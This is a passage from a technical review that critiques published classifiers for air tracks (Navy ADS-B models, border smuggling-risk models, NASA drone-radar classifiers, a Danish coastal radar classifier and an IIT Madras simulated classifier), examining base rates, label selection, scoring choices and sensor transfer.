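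Because 98 per cent of the test tracks were commercial, a program that always answered "commercial" would be right 98 per cent of the time, so the high percentages in the first two columns are not strong evidence that a method works. The last column is a fairer measure, because a random ranking would put 50 per cent of the non-commercial tracks in the lower half. All six methods did much better than that, so the fifteen features clearly carry some information. Soar-RL did about as well as the others, and Zhao argues for it on the grounds that its rules can absorb new knowledge and that it can keep learning in a new environment.

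The lower half of the neural network's ranking is still nearly all commercial, with about 164,000 commercial tracks and 5,800 non-commercial ones, a ratio of 28 to 1. An air-defence crew that treated the whole lower half as possible threats would have a false threat rate of 49 per cent. No crew would set the threshold there, and the bottom 1 per cent of the ranking may contain a much higher proportion of non-commercial aircraft. Zhao reported only the two halves, so the results don't show how well a usable threshold would work.

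### From "not commercial" to "military"

The experiment measured how well a model can rank tracks by their resemblance to commercial flights. Zhao concludes from this demonstration that it is feasible to classify aircraft accurately as military or not, but that conclusion also requires assuming that most aircraft that don't look commercial are military.

Zhao does not define "commercial", and how bad that assumption is depends on what the label meant. If it meant airline and similar business traffic, the other 2 per cent would include private, police and medical flights as well as military ones. Even a perfect classifier trained on these labels would then put a rescue helicopter and a fighter in the same class. ADS-B Exchange has a separate mark for "interesting" aircraft, and *Using Autoencoders To Learn Interesting Features For Detecting Surveillance Aircraft* (2018) explains that these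 typically work for law enforcement or medical transport.

The 2 per cent may instead be the aircraft with a military flag, a field that Salcido and colleagues had extracted from the same feed. That would fit the 1 to 3 per cent that Dästner found in commercial ADS-B data. Survey aircraft would then be labelled correctly, but they would be so few that the model could rank them all near the bottom with almost no effect on its score.

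Either way, an unusual civil flight ranks low, because tracks rank higher the more they resemble the majority of the training data. Few airliners turn as much as the survey aircraft, which turned 1,800 degrees. The ranking of an emergency descent is harder to predict, because averaging dilutes the descent, as it did in Classi-Fly. If an airliner climbs to 35,000 feet, cruises until minute 140 and then drops 25,000 feet in five minutes, its average unsigned altitude change rises from 250 to about 410 feet per minute, roughly what an ordinary flight of that length would show after landing. If a ship's radar first detected the airliner at the start of the descent, the average would be 5,000 feet per minute.

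In an invented example, 98 of every 100 aircraft are civil and two are military, and 5 per cent of the civil aircraft and 60 per cent of the military aircraft move oddly. Out of 100 aircraft, that makes about 4.9 civil and 1.2 military aircraft with odd tracks. About four out of five odd tracks are therefore civil, even though odd motion is twelve times as common among military aircraft, because there are so many more civil aircraft.

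Defining a threat as any aircraft that isn't commercial makes a classifier more likely to label doubtful aircraft as threats, whereas Classi-Fly's shortage of fighter data made it more likely to label them as civil. A bias toward threats is acceptable if the program only selects tracks for a person to review. Johns Hopkins APL (2022), a university laboratory that works on defence projects, presents its own tools for flagging departures from a learned normal pattern in this way. The bias becomes a problem when the display labels a doubtful track "military" instead of "unusual".

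A better second class would need tracks of hostile aircraft, but the Monterey group's open data had none. Zhao lists "adversarial air tracks" and drone patrol patterns as possible additions. Zhao and Kendall (2019) faced the same shortage in war games and used synthetic data in *Modeling Large-Scale Warfighter Cognitive Reasoning and Decision-Making Using Machine Learning*.

### The trial on exercise data

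After RIMPAC 2020, a multinational naval exercise held near Hawaii that August, the group then obtained classified tracks from warships with Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence system. Zhao, Kendall and Schwamm (2021), in *Design, Demonstration, and Proof of Concept Using the Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, report that they adapted the unclassified prototype to this data within a few weeks. They used the same fifteen features, tried learning from a handful of examples, and connected the prototype to a tactical display that showed each alert with a confidence value and a reason.

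That is useful engineering evidence, because data formats, security rules and display software stop many prototypes before anyone can judge their accuracy. The reasons given for an alert should also help a crew, because they can reject it more easily when they know which rule produced it.

Zhao and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the trial, and they don't report how many alerts the program raised, how many of those were for civil aircraft or how many military aircraft it missed. Even a good accuracy figure from an exercise would be hard to apply to an ordinary day. Military aircraft make up a far larger share of the traffic in an exercise than the 2 per cent or less in the training data, so each alert is more likely to be right.

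Their example of a reason is that low, slow objects are anomalous. Salcido and colleagues had found the same combination in the open data and accepted it as ordinary. It is unusual for an airliner in cruise but normal for a light aircraft or a sightseeing helicopter, of which Hawaii has many. The crew can therefore get an accurate explanation of why the program raised an alert even when the alert is about a tourist flight.

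### Flights of interest at the border

At the Air and Marine Operations Center, the threat is smugglers, who may fly the same models of light aircraft as farmers or flying clubs, so recognizing the aircraft type helps little. A high-risk classification also has milder consequences than in air defence, because officers respond by intercepting the flight or meeting it at an airstrip.

*Real-Time Analytics to Support Operational Decision Making* (Neskovic, Sheehan and Gray, 2023) describes how the center's officers must quickly decide which of the thousands of flights entering the United States each day resemble past smuggling flights, how risky each one is and where it will land. They rely on experience, which the center keeps losing through high staff turnover. The models are meant to preserve that experience.

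The training data consists of "historical flights of interest" recorded by radar. Sheehan, Gray and Neskovic (2024), in *Predictive Threat Models for Real-Time Decision Support*, report that the team captured hundreds of features based on position, speed, altitude and heading. The team then used two statistical tests to select the features most closely related to risk. This is a common way to simplify a model, but it can discard a feature that matters only for a rare kind of flight, because that feature has little relation to risk across the whole dataset.

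The models predict whether a flight is high or low risk, what mission it is on, and where it will land. A mission might be to cross the border, or to land just short of it so that the passengers can continue on foot. For the risk and mission models, the team compared adaptive boosting, random forests, logistic regression, naive Bayes, support vector machines and a multilayer perceptron (a type of neural network). They tried each method with ten ways of choosing the features, which made 60 runs.

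### The scores on sanitized data

The real results are sensitive, so Neskovic and colleagues published scores from sanitized data. They say the models' relative performance was similar on the real data, though the values differed. The neural network scored highest on risk, with an accuracy of 87.36 per cent and a weighted F1 score of 86.73 per cent. The best mission model had a weighted F1 of only 53.32 per cent. All ten published risk accuracies match a whole number of correct answers out of 182, which suggests a test set of about that size. The best model would then have 159 correct answers and the worst 153, a difference too small to show that one method is better than another.

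F1 combines precision and recall for one class:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The team chose a weighted average of the F1 scores because one risk class was more common than the other. It also noted that adaptive boosting copes well with classes of unequal size. It said the weighting gives more influence to the rarer class, but the "weighted" option in common machine-learning software weights each class by its number of examples, which gives more influence to the more common class.

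The choice of weighting can change the score greatly. If 85 per cent of the flights in a test set are high risk, a program that always answers "high" has an F1 of 92 per cent for the high-risk class and zero for the low-risk class. Weighting these by class frequency gives an average of 78 per cent, while weighting them by rarity gives 14 per cent. Without the number of flights in each class, a reader can't tell how far the published 86.73 per cent is above such a program's score.

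Neskovic and colleagues don't report how common each label was. Their one example of imbalance is a collection with many more high-risk flights than low-risk ones, the reverse of ordinary traffic. If their real collection was like that, the team had few examples of harmless flights. The harmless flights it did have had already attracted attention.

This selection usefully includes survey aircraft that officers noticed, checked and cleared. These examples teach a model not to flag similar flights, and a random sample of airline traffic would contain hardly any. But scores on this collection don't carry over to all air traffic. Suppose a model finds 90 per cent of smugglers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless flights. With 150 smugglers and 30 harmless flights, it raises 135 correct alerts and 3 false ones, but with 2 smugglers and 2,000 harmless flights, it raises about 2 correct alerts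 and 200 false ones. If officers run the model only on tracks they have already picked out, the ratio of correct to false alerts will fall somewhere in between.

### Who examined the flight

Selective labelling can affect the high and low labels in the collection. It occurs when past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. Nobody knows whether a flight carried drugs unless someone searched it or caught the crew, and officers search the flights they already suspect.

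In the following invented figures, smuggling is equally common among low-flying arrivals from the south and all other arrivals, but officers examine the first group ten times as often. For simplicity, the officers pick flights at random within each group.

| | Low flights from the south | Other flights |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Smuggling flights | 100 | 100 |
| Flights examined | 1,000 | 100 |
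| Smuggling flights found | 10 | 1 |
| Apparent rate if unexamined flights count as harmless | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Apparent rate if unexamined flights are left out | 1% | 1% |

If unexamined flights count as harmless, a model learns that low flights from the south are ten times as risky, although the only difference is how often officers examined them. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the error, because the test labels contain it too. Leaving out the unexamined flights gives the correct rate here, but only because the officers chose at random within each group. Real officers choose the flights that look most suspicious, so the examined flights would be riskier than the others in their group.

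How much of this applies to the border models depends on who assigned the labels, which neither paper states. Training on flights of interest suggests that the team left ordinary flights out instead of counting them as harmless, so the simplest form of the problem may not arise. Another form may, because Neskovic and colleagues describe the model as "joining the experience and minds of all current and previous enforcement officers", which suggests that at least some labels record an officer's judgement and not the result of a search. If an officer once judged a survey flight to be high risk and nobody followed it up, that label would train the model to flag the next survey flight, and the score would count the flag as correct.

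Sheehan and colleagues split the data by whole flights and conclude that the model should perform the same on live data as on the test set. The split prevents data from one flight from appearing in both the training and test sets, which could inflate the test results. It does not address how the flights were selected, since both sets come from the same flights of interest. The team also doubled the number of tracks for its landing-location models by adding similar aircraft with comparable motion, origins and destinations. Because the added flights resemble the existing ones, they probably include few unfamiliar flights.

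The 2024 results cover only landing locations. The team multiplied them by a random coefficient for security, so only the ratios between them are meaningful. Choosing between a general model and a specialized one for each of eight headings raised the reported share of predictions within one degree of the true landing place from 45.5 to 66.5 per cent, a relative improvement of about 46 per cent. Part of that gain may be luck, because the team appears to have chosen the better model for each heading using the same scores that it then combined into the final result. The method also assumes that each flight has a dominant heading, but an aircraft flying survey lines north and south doesn't have one.

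The team uses feedback from officers to refine the models. This can correct false alerts if officers report what they found when they checked a flagged flight. Officers are less likely to check a smuggler whom the model rates as low risk, so the mistake may never enter the records used to train the next version. Searching a small random sample of low-risk flights would supply the missing labels, but officers would spend some time on flights that are nearly always harmless.

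## NASA's test of a classifier trained on flight logs and used on radar tracks

The Navy group published no accuracy figure after adapting its prototype from ADS-B data to tracks from warships, but NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia published figures for a similar change of sensor. In *Aerial Object Trajectory Classification by Training on Flight Controller Data*, Holbrook, Garrett and colleagues trained a classifier on flight logs recorded aboard aircraft, then tested it on radar tracks. It was right about 99 per cent of the time on the logs and 79.7 per cent of the time on the first second of a radar track.

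### Why NASA turned to flight logs

In August 2019, NASA flew an eight-rotor drone that carried a small radar and ICAROUS, software that steers a drone away from other aircraft. Dolph, Szatkowski and colleagues report in *Aircraft Classification Using radar from small Unmanned Aerial Systems* that in 25 staged encounters the software manoeuvred the drone 16 times to avoid the approaching aircraft and 11 times to avoid something else, such as an echo from the ground. These false alarms led the team to train a classifier on the radar tracks to label each one as a Cessna 172 light aeroplane, a fixed-wing drone called the Tempest, or "not an aircraft".

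Of the 275 tracks that lasted at least a second, 232 were not aircraft. The classifier labelled 84.4 per cent of the tracks correctly, the same share as a program that always answers "not an aircraft". Unlike such a program, it found 31 of the 43 aircraft tracks, but 43 tracks of two aircraft are very little evidence of how well it detects aircraft.

Flight logs are much easier to get than radar tracks, because most drones record their position and velocity on every flight. But there are no flight logs for clutter and birds, so Holbrook and colleagues had to drop that class, which had caused the false alarms, and replace it with multirotor drones.

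The new results are hard to compare with the old ones. Holbrook and colleagues note that the best recall for light aeroplanes rose from 70 to 100 per cent. But the earlier figure counted as errors only aeroplanes mistaken for "not an aircraft", a mistake the new classifier could not make.

| Class | Flight logs used for training | Radar tracks used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing drone | 178.2 hours, 229 flights, three models including the Tempest | 22 tracks of the Tempest |
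| Multirotor drone | 24.2 hours, 192 flights, three models | 16 tracks of the Alta X |
| Light aeroplane | 1.6 hours, one flight of a Cessna 206H | 21 tracks of the Cessna 172 |

The 59 radar tracks total about 29 minutes. The aeroplane and Tempest tracks come from the 2019 encounters, and the team recorded the Alta X in 2021 with a ground-based radar of the same model.

The scarce class in this test was a civil one, the light aeroplane, which supplied less than 1 per cent of the training hours. NASA had plenty of logs from its own drones. A defender would usually have plenty of data on civil aircraft and little on threats.

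### Thirteen numbers from each second

The classifier cuts each log into windows of one to five seconds and computes thirteen features from three quantities:

- horizontal speed: average, maximum, minimum and variance
- vertical velocity: average, maximum, minimum, variance and the number of times it changes sign
- total speed: average, maximum, minimum and variance

A log gives velocity as north, east and down components. Horizontal speed is √(north² + east²), and vertical velocity is the down component with its sign reversed. The radar has its own three axes, so the team used a second set of formulas to get the same thirteen features from the radar tracks.

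The earlier classifier had 24 features, four of which were statistics of the radar cross-section (RCS). An aircraft's log contains no measurement of its own radar echo, so Holbrook and colleagues removed RCS from the radar data as well. Losing RCS may have hurt the classification of unusual flights more than any other part of the switch, because apparent size can still separate an aeroplane from a drone when both fly at the same speed. However, the radar's RCS values were only estimates, because nobody had calibrated them against an object of known RCS.

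The flight logs and radar tracks also had to have the same number of readings per second. The radar updated its tracks nine times a second, while the logs had 10 readings a second for multirotors, 25 for fixed-wing drones and 200 for the Cessna. Vertical velocity that jitters around zero can change sign up to 199 times in a second of the Cessna's log, but at most eight times in a second of radar track. A classifier trained on the raw logs might therefore have recognized the Cessna by its recorder's high sampling rate. The team resampled every log to 9 Hz, using a filter to remove jitter too fast for that rate to represent.

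Resampling equalizes the number of readings but not their errors. Suppose an aircraft flies at a constant speed and each of nine radar readings has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The average of the nine is typically off by 0.33 m/s. The maximum is about 1.5 m/s too high, the minimum about 1.5 m/s too low, and the variance is 1 m²/s² when it should be zero. Real errors in a tracker's output are not independent, but sensor noise still distorts averages less than it distorts the other features.

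Vertical velocity could also be wrong because the radar tilted with the drone that carried it. Dolph and colleagues left a correction for this tilt to future work, and Holbrook and colleagues do not describe one. A tilt of 5 degrees can make level flight at 50 m/s look like a climb or descent of 4.4 m/s, but it does not change the total speed.

A support vector machine then treats the thirteen numbers as a point in a thirteen-dimensional space and draws boundaries between the classes. In the version NASA used, each training example influences the answer for a new point in proportion to exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between them and γ sets how quickly the influence fades. For a flight unlike anything in the logs, every influence is close to zero. The program still has to output one of its three classes, and constants set during training determine which one.

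### The score on the logs

Holbrook and colleagues call the 99 per cent figure training accuracy, because they scored the classifier on the same logs it had learned from.

The classifier's accuracy of 98.9 per cent with one-second windows is also less impressive than it sounds, because fixed-wing drones account for 87 per cent of the logged hours. A program that labelled everything a fixed-wing drone would score about 87 per cent. One that sorted the drones perfectly but always labelled the Cessna a drone would score 99.2 per cent.

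### The score on radar

The fairest test for collision avoidance uses only the start of each track, since the drone has to react soon after the radar detects an aircraft. But the scores in the last column cover every second of every track.

| Class | Recall, first second | Recall, first four seconds | Recall, any second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing drone | 68.2% | 84.2% | 65.9% |
| Multirotor drone | 68.8% | 80.0% | 98.1% |
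| Light aeroplane | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| All | 79.7% | 88.9% | 87.7% |

The fixed-wing class had by far the most training data, and the Tempest appears in both its training logs and its test tracks. The class still has the worst recall in two of the three columns, so a shortage of examples can't be the main reason for its errors.

Accuracy rose from 79.7 per cent (47 of 59 tracks) at one second to 88.9 per cent (48 of 54) at four seconds, but the two scores cover different sets of tracks because five were too short for the longer test. At one second, the classifier had got one of those five right, an aeroplane. If it had got the other four wrong, its one-second score on the remaining 54 tracks was 85.2 per cent, and the extra time added less than 4 points. If it had got them right, the extra time added 11 points. At five seconds accuracy fell to 86.5 per cent, probably by chance, since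 one track is worth almost 2 points.

### How much of the fall comes from the radar

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that sensor noise, which flight logs don't have, is one cause of the fall from 98.9 to 79.7 per cent. In a follow-up at Langley, *Classifying Aircraft using Velocity Data with Support Vector Machines*, Dihel, Dolph and colleagues plotted the speed in each radar track and found a more specific fault. The speed usually started too high and then came down. They believe the radar's Kalman filter overestimates speed until it has collected more data.

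An inflated speed should make an aircraft look like a member of a faster class. The published precision and recall are enough to reconstruct all twelve errors in the first-second test. Eight fit this pattern, with five multirotors classified as fixed-wing drones and three Tempests as light aeroplanes. The other four were Tempests classified as multirotors, a slower class. Correcting the eight would raise the accuracy to 93.2 per cent, so the inflated speed can explain at most about 13 or 14 of the 19 points.

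The scores on whole tracks support this division. When the early seconds are only a small part of the test, recall for multirotors rises from 69 to 98 per cent, as expected if the inflated speed caused most of their errors. Recall for the Tempest stays at about two thirds, and most of its errors are now misclassifications as a multirotor.

The remaining difference could have several causes, and the experiment changed all of them at once. The radar added noise and tilt. The test flights were new to the classifier, while the log score came from flights it had already seen. Two of the three classes used different aircraft models in training and testing, and fixed-wing drones fell from 87 per cent of the training data to 37 per cent of the test tracks. The logs covered whole flights, while the aeroplane and Tempest tracks came from staged encounters.

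Testing the classifier on logs left out of its training would have shown how much worse it did on new flights, even with the same sensor. To isolate the radar's effect, the team could have run the classifier on the radar track and the aircraft's own log for the same seconds of flight. Since most aircraft keep such logs, this would probably have taken little extra work.

### One Cessna in training and another in the test

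The perfect recall for light aeroplanes is the most important result for civil flights. Holbrook and colleagues attribute it to the Cessna's tendency to fly faster than either kind of drone, which made even 1.6 hours of logs enough to identify it.

The inflated speeds probably helped too, by widening the gap in speed between the Cessna and the drones at the moment of the test. Over whole tracks, the classifier's recall for the Cessna is between 92.5 and 94.4 per cent, depending on the length of the window. If a defender counted small drones as a threat class, the false threat rate for the Cessna in ordinary flight would be zero on the first second of each track but 7.5 per cent, or about one in thirteen, over all the one-second windows.

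The Cessna also followed a plan. Dolph and colleagues describe two manoeuvres, head-on and crossing, flown 577 feet above the drone for safety. The 21 tracks come from 15 such runs, a small number even for estimating recall on flights like these.

The radar's settings narrowed the test further. To keep out clutter, the team set separate limits on distance, velocity and track confidence for each type of encounter. A Cessna flying at an unexpected speed might have produced no track, and so would not have counted as an error.

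Unusual light aeroplanes often fly slowly. If one is taking photographs at an airspeed of 30 m/s into a 12 m/s headwind, the radar measures its ground speed of 18 m/s, which a drone could easily match. An aerobatic aeroplane would be fast enough to distinguish from a drone, but its vertical velocity would change in ways that one flight of a Cessna 206H is unlikely to have included. Without RCS, the classifier has no evidence of size that might correct a mistake in either case. The 100 per cent result applies only to a Cessna in cruise, because NASA did not test anything else in the class.

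### Average speed alone

Changing the sensor need not reduce performance much if the classifier uses a feature that both sensors measure well. Dihel and colleagues trained two new classifiers, a support vector machine and a likelihood ratio test, on average speed alone. The likelihood ratio test fits a bell curve to each class's speeds and picks the class whose curve is highest at the observed speed. The two classifiers performed almost identically, so the table shows only the support vector machine, next to the earlier one with thirteen features.

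| Trained on | Features | Accuracy, first second of radar track | Accuracy, any second of radar track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight logs | Thirteen | 79.7% | 87.7% |
| Flight logs | Average speed | 71.6% | 95.6% |
| Radar tracks | Average speed | 75.2% | 95.9% |

The last two rows give the best estimate of how much the change of sensor reduces accuracy. Training on logs instead of radar lowered accuracy by 3.6 points in the first second and by 0.3 points over whole tracks. The true reduction may be smaller, because the radar-trained classifier had an advantage in both tests. For the first-second test, it had been trained on the rest of the same tracks. For the whole-track test, the team split seconds at random between the training and test sets, so neighbouring seconds of one track could appear in both.

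The low scores in the first second therefore come mostly from errors in the radar's early estimates, which affect a classifier however it was trained. Dihel and colleagues suggest ignoring the first moments of a track or measuring the radar's usual error and subtracting it. They also suspect that the thirteen features did better at the start because those features depend less on average speed.

The training data changed along with the features, so the last column does not by itself show that twelve of the thirteen features did harm, though Dihel and colleagues think they may have. The follow-up describes its data as the same, but it lists 6.9 hours of Tempest logs where Holbrook and colleagues list 152. Fixed-wing drones therefore fell from 87 to 48 per cent of the logged hours, which alone could have moved the boundary between the classes. The follow-up also left out periods when the radar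 was not facing the aircraft.

Two features introduced in the follow-up, which measure how unsteadily an aircraft flies, give clearer evidence of harm. The program fits a straight line to the speeds in a short window and takes the logarithm of the variance of the residuals, either in absolute terms or relative to the speed. The team expected a heavy aeroplane to hold its speed more steadily than a small drone. A classifier using only the relative version was 80.4 per cent accurate on one-second windows of the logs. On radar tracks its accuracy was between 33 and 52 per cent, even after the team had retrained it on radar data. Guessing among the three classes would give 33 per cent.

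Dihel and colleagues point out that a less precise sensor adds its own variance and that smoothing removes variance. The aircraft also carried different flight controllers, which may have made the classes look more different in the logs than they were in the air. Most of the difference disappeared when a single radar tracked all the aircraft.

This is a problem for unusual civil flights. Unsteadiness, climbing and turning would help a classifier tell an aeroplane in slow flight from a drone at the same speed, but features of this kind are the most sensitive to the sensor. Average speed transfers well, but a classifier that relies on it labels every aeroplane below some speed as a drone. Dihel and colleagues acknowledge that average speed works less well where different types fly at similar speeds. Their 96 per cent figure comes from the same staged Cessna flights as before.

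### A Danish classifier for coastal radar

In *A recursive kinematic random forest and alpha beta filter classifier*, Jochumsen, Østergaard and colleagues (2016) report that a Danish classifier was 82.6 per cent accurate on simulated data and 79.7 per cent accurate on real data. The two figures come from separate experiments with different classes, so the 2.9-point gap is not evidence that changing the data source causes only a small loss.

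In the first experiment, the team trained and tested on four invented types of object that moved at similar speeds but accelerated differently. In the second, it trained on real data and tested on six real classes: birds, inflatable boats, stationary objects at sea, large ships, helicopters and commercial aircraft. The team did not train a classifier on the simulated tracks and test it on the real ones.

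The radar measures only distance and bearing, so the classifier works from ten successive positions, which can take up to 30 seconds to collect. It uses these to compute speeds, accelerations and the distance to the coast. Recall averaged 79.7 per cent across the six classes, ranging from 61.5 per cent for large ships to 99.5 per cent for stationary objects. It was 99.2 per cent for commercial aircraft and 87.8 per cent for helicopters, and all the misclassified helicopters were labelled as birds.

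The real training data came from a mix of sensors. *Radar Target Classification using Recursive Knowledge-Based Methods* (Jochumsen, 2016), the thesis behind the classifier, lists ADS-B for commercial aircraft, a similar broadcast system for ships, GPS loggers and radar tracks labelled by hand. To make these comparable, Jochumsen smoothed each training track using the positions before and after each point. A classifier in use can't do this because the later positions don't exist yet, so it works with rougher tracks than it was trained on.

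A recording from the Horns Rev wind farms in the North Sea, made with a different radar from those that supplied the training data, gives better evidence about a change of sensor. In the six-class test, Jochumsen found that the classifier recognized 67.9 per cent of the birds and called only 1.9 per cent of them helicopters. At Horns Rev, it labelled nearly all the birds as helicopters or left them as "unknown". The team attributes this to the new radar and the strong wind, which gave the birds speeds that no bird in the training data had, but the recording doesn't show which mattered more.

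The same recording contains an unusual civil flight by what the team identified as a small aircraft. It circled one wind farm and then the other at a ground speed below its stall speed, probably because of the wind. The classifier correctly labelled it a small aircraft, which is encouraging, but this classifier had no drone class. NASA's classifiers would have had to distinguish the same slow aircraft from two kinds of drone using only its velocity.

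## An eight-class classifier built entirely on simulated flights

NASA and the Danish team had recordings of the aircraft they tried to recognize. Few researchers can record bombers and air-to-air missiles, so Tenzing Bhutia, Subash Kumaraguru and Devaprakash Muniraj of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras simulated all eight of their classes, including the harmless ones. Their paper, *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, reports 88 per cent accuracy in identifying the type of aircraft and 93 per cent in identifying its intent. Both figures are for simulated flights, in which airliners fly at less than half the cruising speed of real ones.

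The classifier is designed to run aboard a combat aircraft, which the paper calls the ownship, and to classify one other aircraft at a time. India's Aeronautical Development Agency paid for the work and advised the team on how the various aircraft behave.

### Limits for each class

The team gave each class ranges for altitude, speed, climb rate, turn rate and acceleration, based on typical missions. These ranges form the class's simulation envelope, the limits within which the simulator generates its flights. The turn rates here are converted from radians.

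| Class | Altitude (thousand ft) | Speed (m/s) | Climb rate (m/s) | Turn rate (degrees/s) | Acceleration (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-to-air missile | 0.1 to 100 | 200 to 500 | 100 to 200 | 17 to 23 | 1 to 10 |
| Multi-role fighter | 0 to 50 | 50 to 390 | 2 to 110 | 3 to 23 | −3 to 9 |
| Bomber | 0 to 50 | 75 to 105 | 2 to 25 | 3 to 11 | −1 to 4 |
| Airliner | 0 to 45 | 75 to 105 | 2 to 40 | 3 to 11 | 0 to 3 |
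| Small civilian aircraft | 0 to 36 | 75 to 105 | 2 to 35 | 3 to 11 | 0 to 3 |
| Military helicopter | 0 to 20 | 0 to 250 | 2 to 28 | 3 to 6 | 0 to 3 |
| Civilian helicopter | 0 to 15 | 0 to 200 | 2 to 20 | 3 to 6 | 0 to 2 |
| Small unmanned aircraft | 0 to 10 | 20 to 50 | 2 to 10 | 3 to 6 | 0.5 to 4 |

To make a trajectory, the program starts with one of four standard motion models, such as a steady turn in three dimensions. An optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters and the starting position to make this penalty as small as possible:

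penalty = Σ λᵢ · Σ [F(gᵢ − Uᵢ) + F(Lᵢ − gᵢ)]

Here gᵢ is one of the limited quantities, Uᵢ and Lᵢ are its upper and lower limits, and λᵢ is its weight. The inner sum runs over the time steps and the outer sum over the quantities. F(x) equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise, so a value inside the limits adds nothing to the sum.

The generator therefore penalizes violations but does not forbid them. With a weight of 1, an airliner that flies at 106 m/s for all 1,000 time steps adds 1,000 to the penalty, while one at 230 m/s adds 125,000. The optimizer might accept the first trajectory, but it would almost certainly replace the second with a slower one.

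The program also tracks which combinations of speed, climb rate and acceleration it has already produced, and steers new trajectories toward the ones it has missed. It therefore generates very steep climbs as well as gentle ones, whereas a log of airline traffic contains thousands of gentle climbs for every very steep one. A simulator could supply the unusual civil flights that real collections lack, but only if its envelope includes them.

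To get the radar cross-section (RCS), the team used software that computes each aircraft's echo. The team also added a second penalty to produce attacks, in which the aircraft must point toward the ownship and close on it for part of the trajectory.

### Nine measurements and three classifiers

Each class has 500 trajectories of 20 seconds, with 50 readings a second. The team used 70 per cent of the trajectories for training, 10 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing. If the split was even across classes, the test set would have about 100 trajectories per class, or 2,000 one-second windows per class.

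The classifiers predict an aircraft's type from nine of the thirteen features in each reading. They leave out the range and the three angles, which describe where the aircraft is relative to the ownship and matter only for intent.

The program summarizes each of the nine features over a window with eleven statistics, including the mean, the extremes and the quartiles. The resulting 99 numbers go to a support vector machine and to a simple neural network. A third classifier, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), processes the 50 raw readings in order. Used alone, the neural network classified 81 per cent of the test windows correctly, the support vector machine 76 per cent and the LSTM 74 per cent.

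One second of data is very little evidence, so the team combined the three classifiers and then combined each second with the ones before it.

### How the beliefs are combined

The method comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, in which evidence can support a set of classes without favouring any one of them. Suppose the neural network gives a window a 50 per cent probability of being a bomber, 40 per cent of being an airliner and 10 per cent of being a small civilian aircraft. Because the network is right 81 per cent of the time, the program multiplies these figures by 0.81, which gives 0.405, 0.324 and 0.081. The remaining 0.19 goes to "any class" to allow for the network's errors.

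The team had noticed that its classifiers often confused bombers with airliners and civilian helicopters with military ones, so it added two sets, "bomber or airliner" and "either helicopter". For each pair, the program computes

α = |difference between the two beliefs| / (sum of the two beliefs).

Each class keeps a share α of its belief, and the rest goes to the set. In the example, α is 0.081 / 0.729, or about 0.11. The bomber keeps 0.045, the airliner keeps 0.036, and the set "bomber or airliner" receives 0.648, which makes it the answer.

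For a single classifier, the two-class set is a better prediction than either class alone unless one class has more than about 78 per cent of their combined probability.

When two classifiers disagree, the combined result depends on how the conflicting belief is reassigned. In this simplified example, one classifier puts 0.8 on "bomber", the other puts 0.8 on "airliner", and each leaves 0.2 on "any class". An aircraft cannot be both, so 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the belief is in conflict.

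| Combination rule | Treatment of the conflict | Bomber | Airliner | Bomber or airliner | Any class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Discards it and scales up the rest | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Yager | Moves it to "any class" | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.68 |
| IIT Madras | Moves it to the pair | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The last answer is the most useful of the three because it rules out a missile and shows the pilot what to settle next, perhaps by looking for a transponder reply or an ADS-B broadcast. Answering with a set of classes is a form of abstention, and it helps when the set contains the true class and another source can be used to distinguish between its members.

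It doesn't help with a confusion that the designers did not foresee. The program has no set for "airliner or fighter", because simulated airliners and fighters were seldom hard to separate. It also can't recognize a flight that resembles none of its classes (out-of-distribution detection). The belief that each classifier assigns to "any class" is its average error rate, which stays the same however strange the flight is. When all three classifiers fully agree on a class outside the two pairs, the combined belief in "any class" shrinks to 0.19 × 0.24 × 0.26, or about 1 per cent.

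Combining evidence over time can make the program more confident in a wrong answer. Under Dempster's rule, if each second of data assigns 0.6 to "fighter" and 0.4 to "any class", the belief in "fighter" after five seconds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 0.99. This calculation assumes that each second provides independent evidence. But if an airliner looks like a fighter because the training data had the wrong speeds, it will look like one every second, and the program's confidence will grow without any new information. Five equally strong seconds of evidence for "airliner" would then only bring the two beliefs level.

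### The 88 per cent

The full method classified 88 per cent of the test windows correctly. Dempster's rule, with the same three classifiers and the same combination over time, scored 85 per cent. In 89 per cent of trajectories, more than ten of the twenty windows were classified correctly, and in 85 per cent, more than ten consecutive windows were correct.

The scoring explains some of the improvement. For whole trajectories, an answer counts as correct if the set with the most belief contains the true class, and the same rule presumably applies to single windows. A program that answered "bomber or airliner" for every bomber and every airliner would therefore score 100 per cent on both classes without telling them apart.

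The number of misclassified bomber windows fell from 475 with Dempster's rule to 251, or from about 24 per cent to 13 per cent if there were 2,000 bomber windows in total. Some of the 224 windows no longer misclassified probably changed from a wrong single class to a set of classes that includes the right one. That helps a pilot who would otherwise have mistaken a bomber for an airliner, but it is not enough for a pilot who needs to know which of the two it is.

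The other classes differed mainly in how soon the program classified them correctly. It classified more than 95 per cent of missiles and small drones correctly from the first second onward, and more than 75 per cent of bombers, fighters, civilian helicopters and small civilian aircraft. It took longer with airliners and military helicopters, becoming consistently correct somewhere between the second and tenth windows. An airliner could therefore be mislabelled for several seconds even in a simulation that matched the training data.

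The table of limits explains much of this order. Simulated missiles must turn at 17 degrees a second or more and climb at 100 m/s or more, and fighters are the only other class that can do so. Small drones fly too slowly to be confused with most other classes. Bombers, airliners and small civilian aircraft have the same ranges of speed and turn rate, so the classifier has to separate them by RCS and small differences in the other limits.

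### An airliner at cruising speed

A jet airliner typically cruises at about 230 m/s, or Mach 0.78, at around 35,000 feet. The table limits simulated airliners to speeds between 75 and 105 m/s, roughly those of a real airliner shortly after take-off or on approach. Only the fighter, air-to-air missile and military helicopter classes may fly at 230 m/s.

The altitude excludes the helicopter, which stays below 20,000 feet. The missile would have to be climbing and turning hard. That leaves the fighter, whose speed and altitude ranges include the airliner's.

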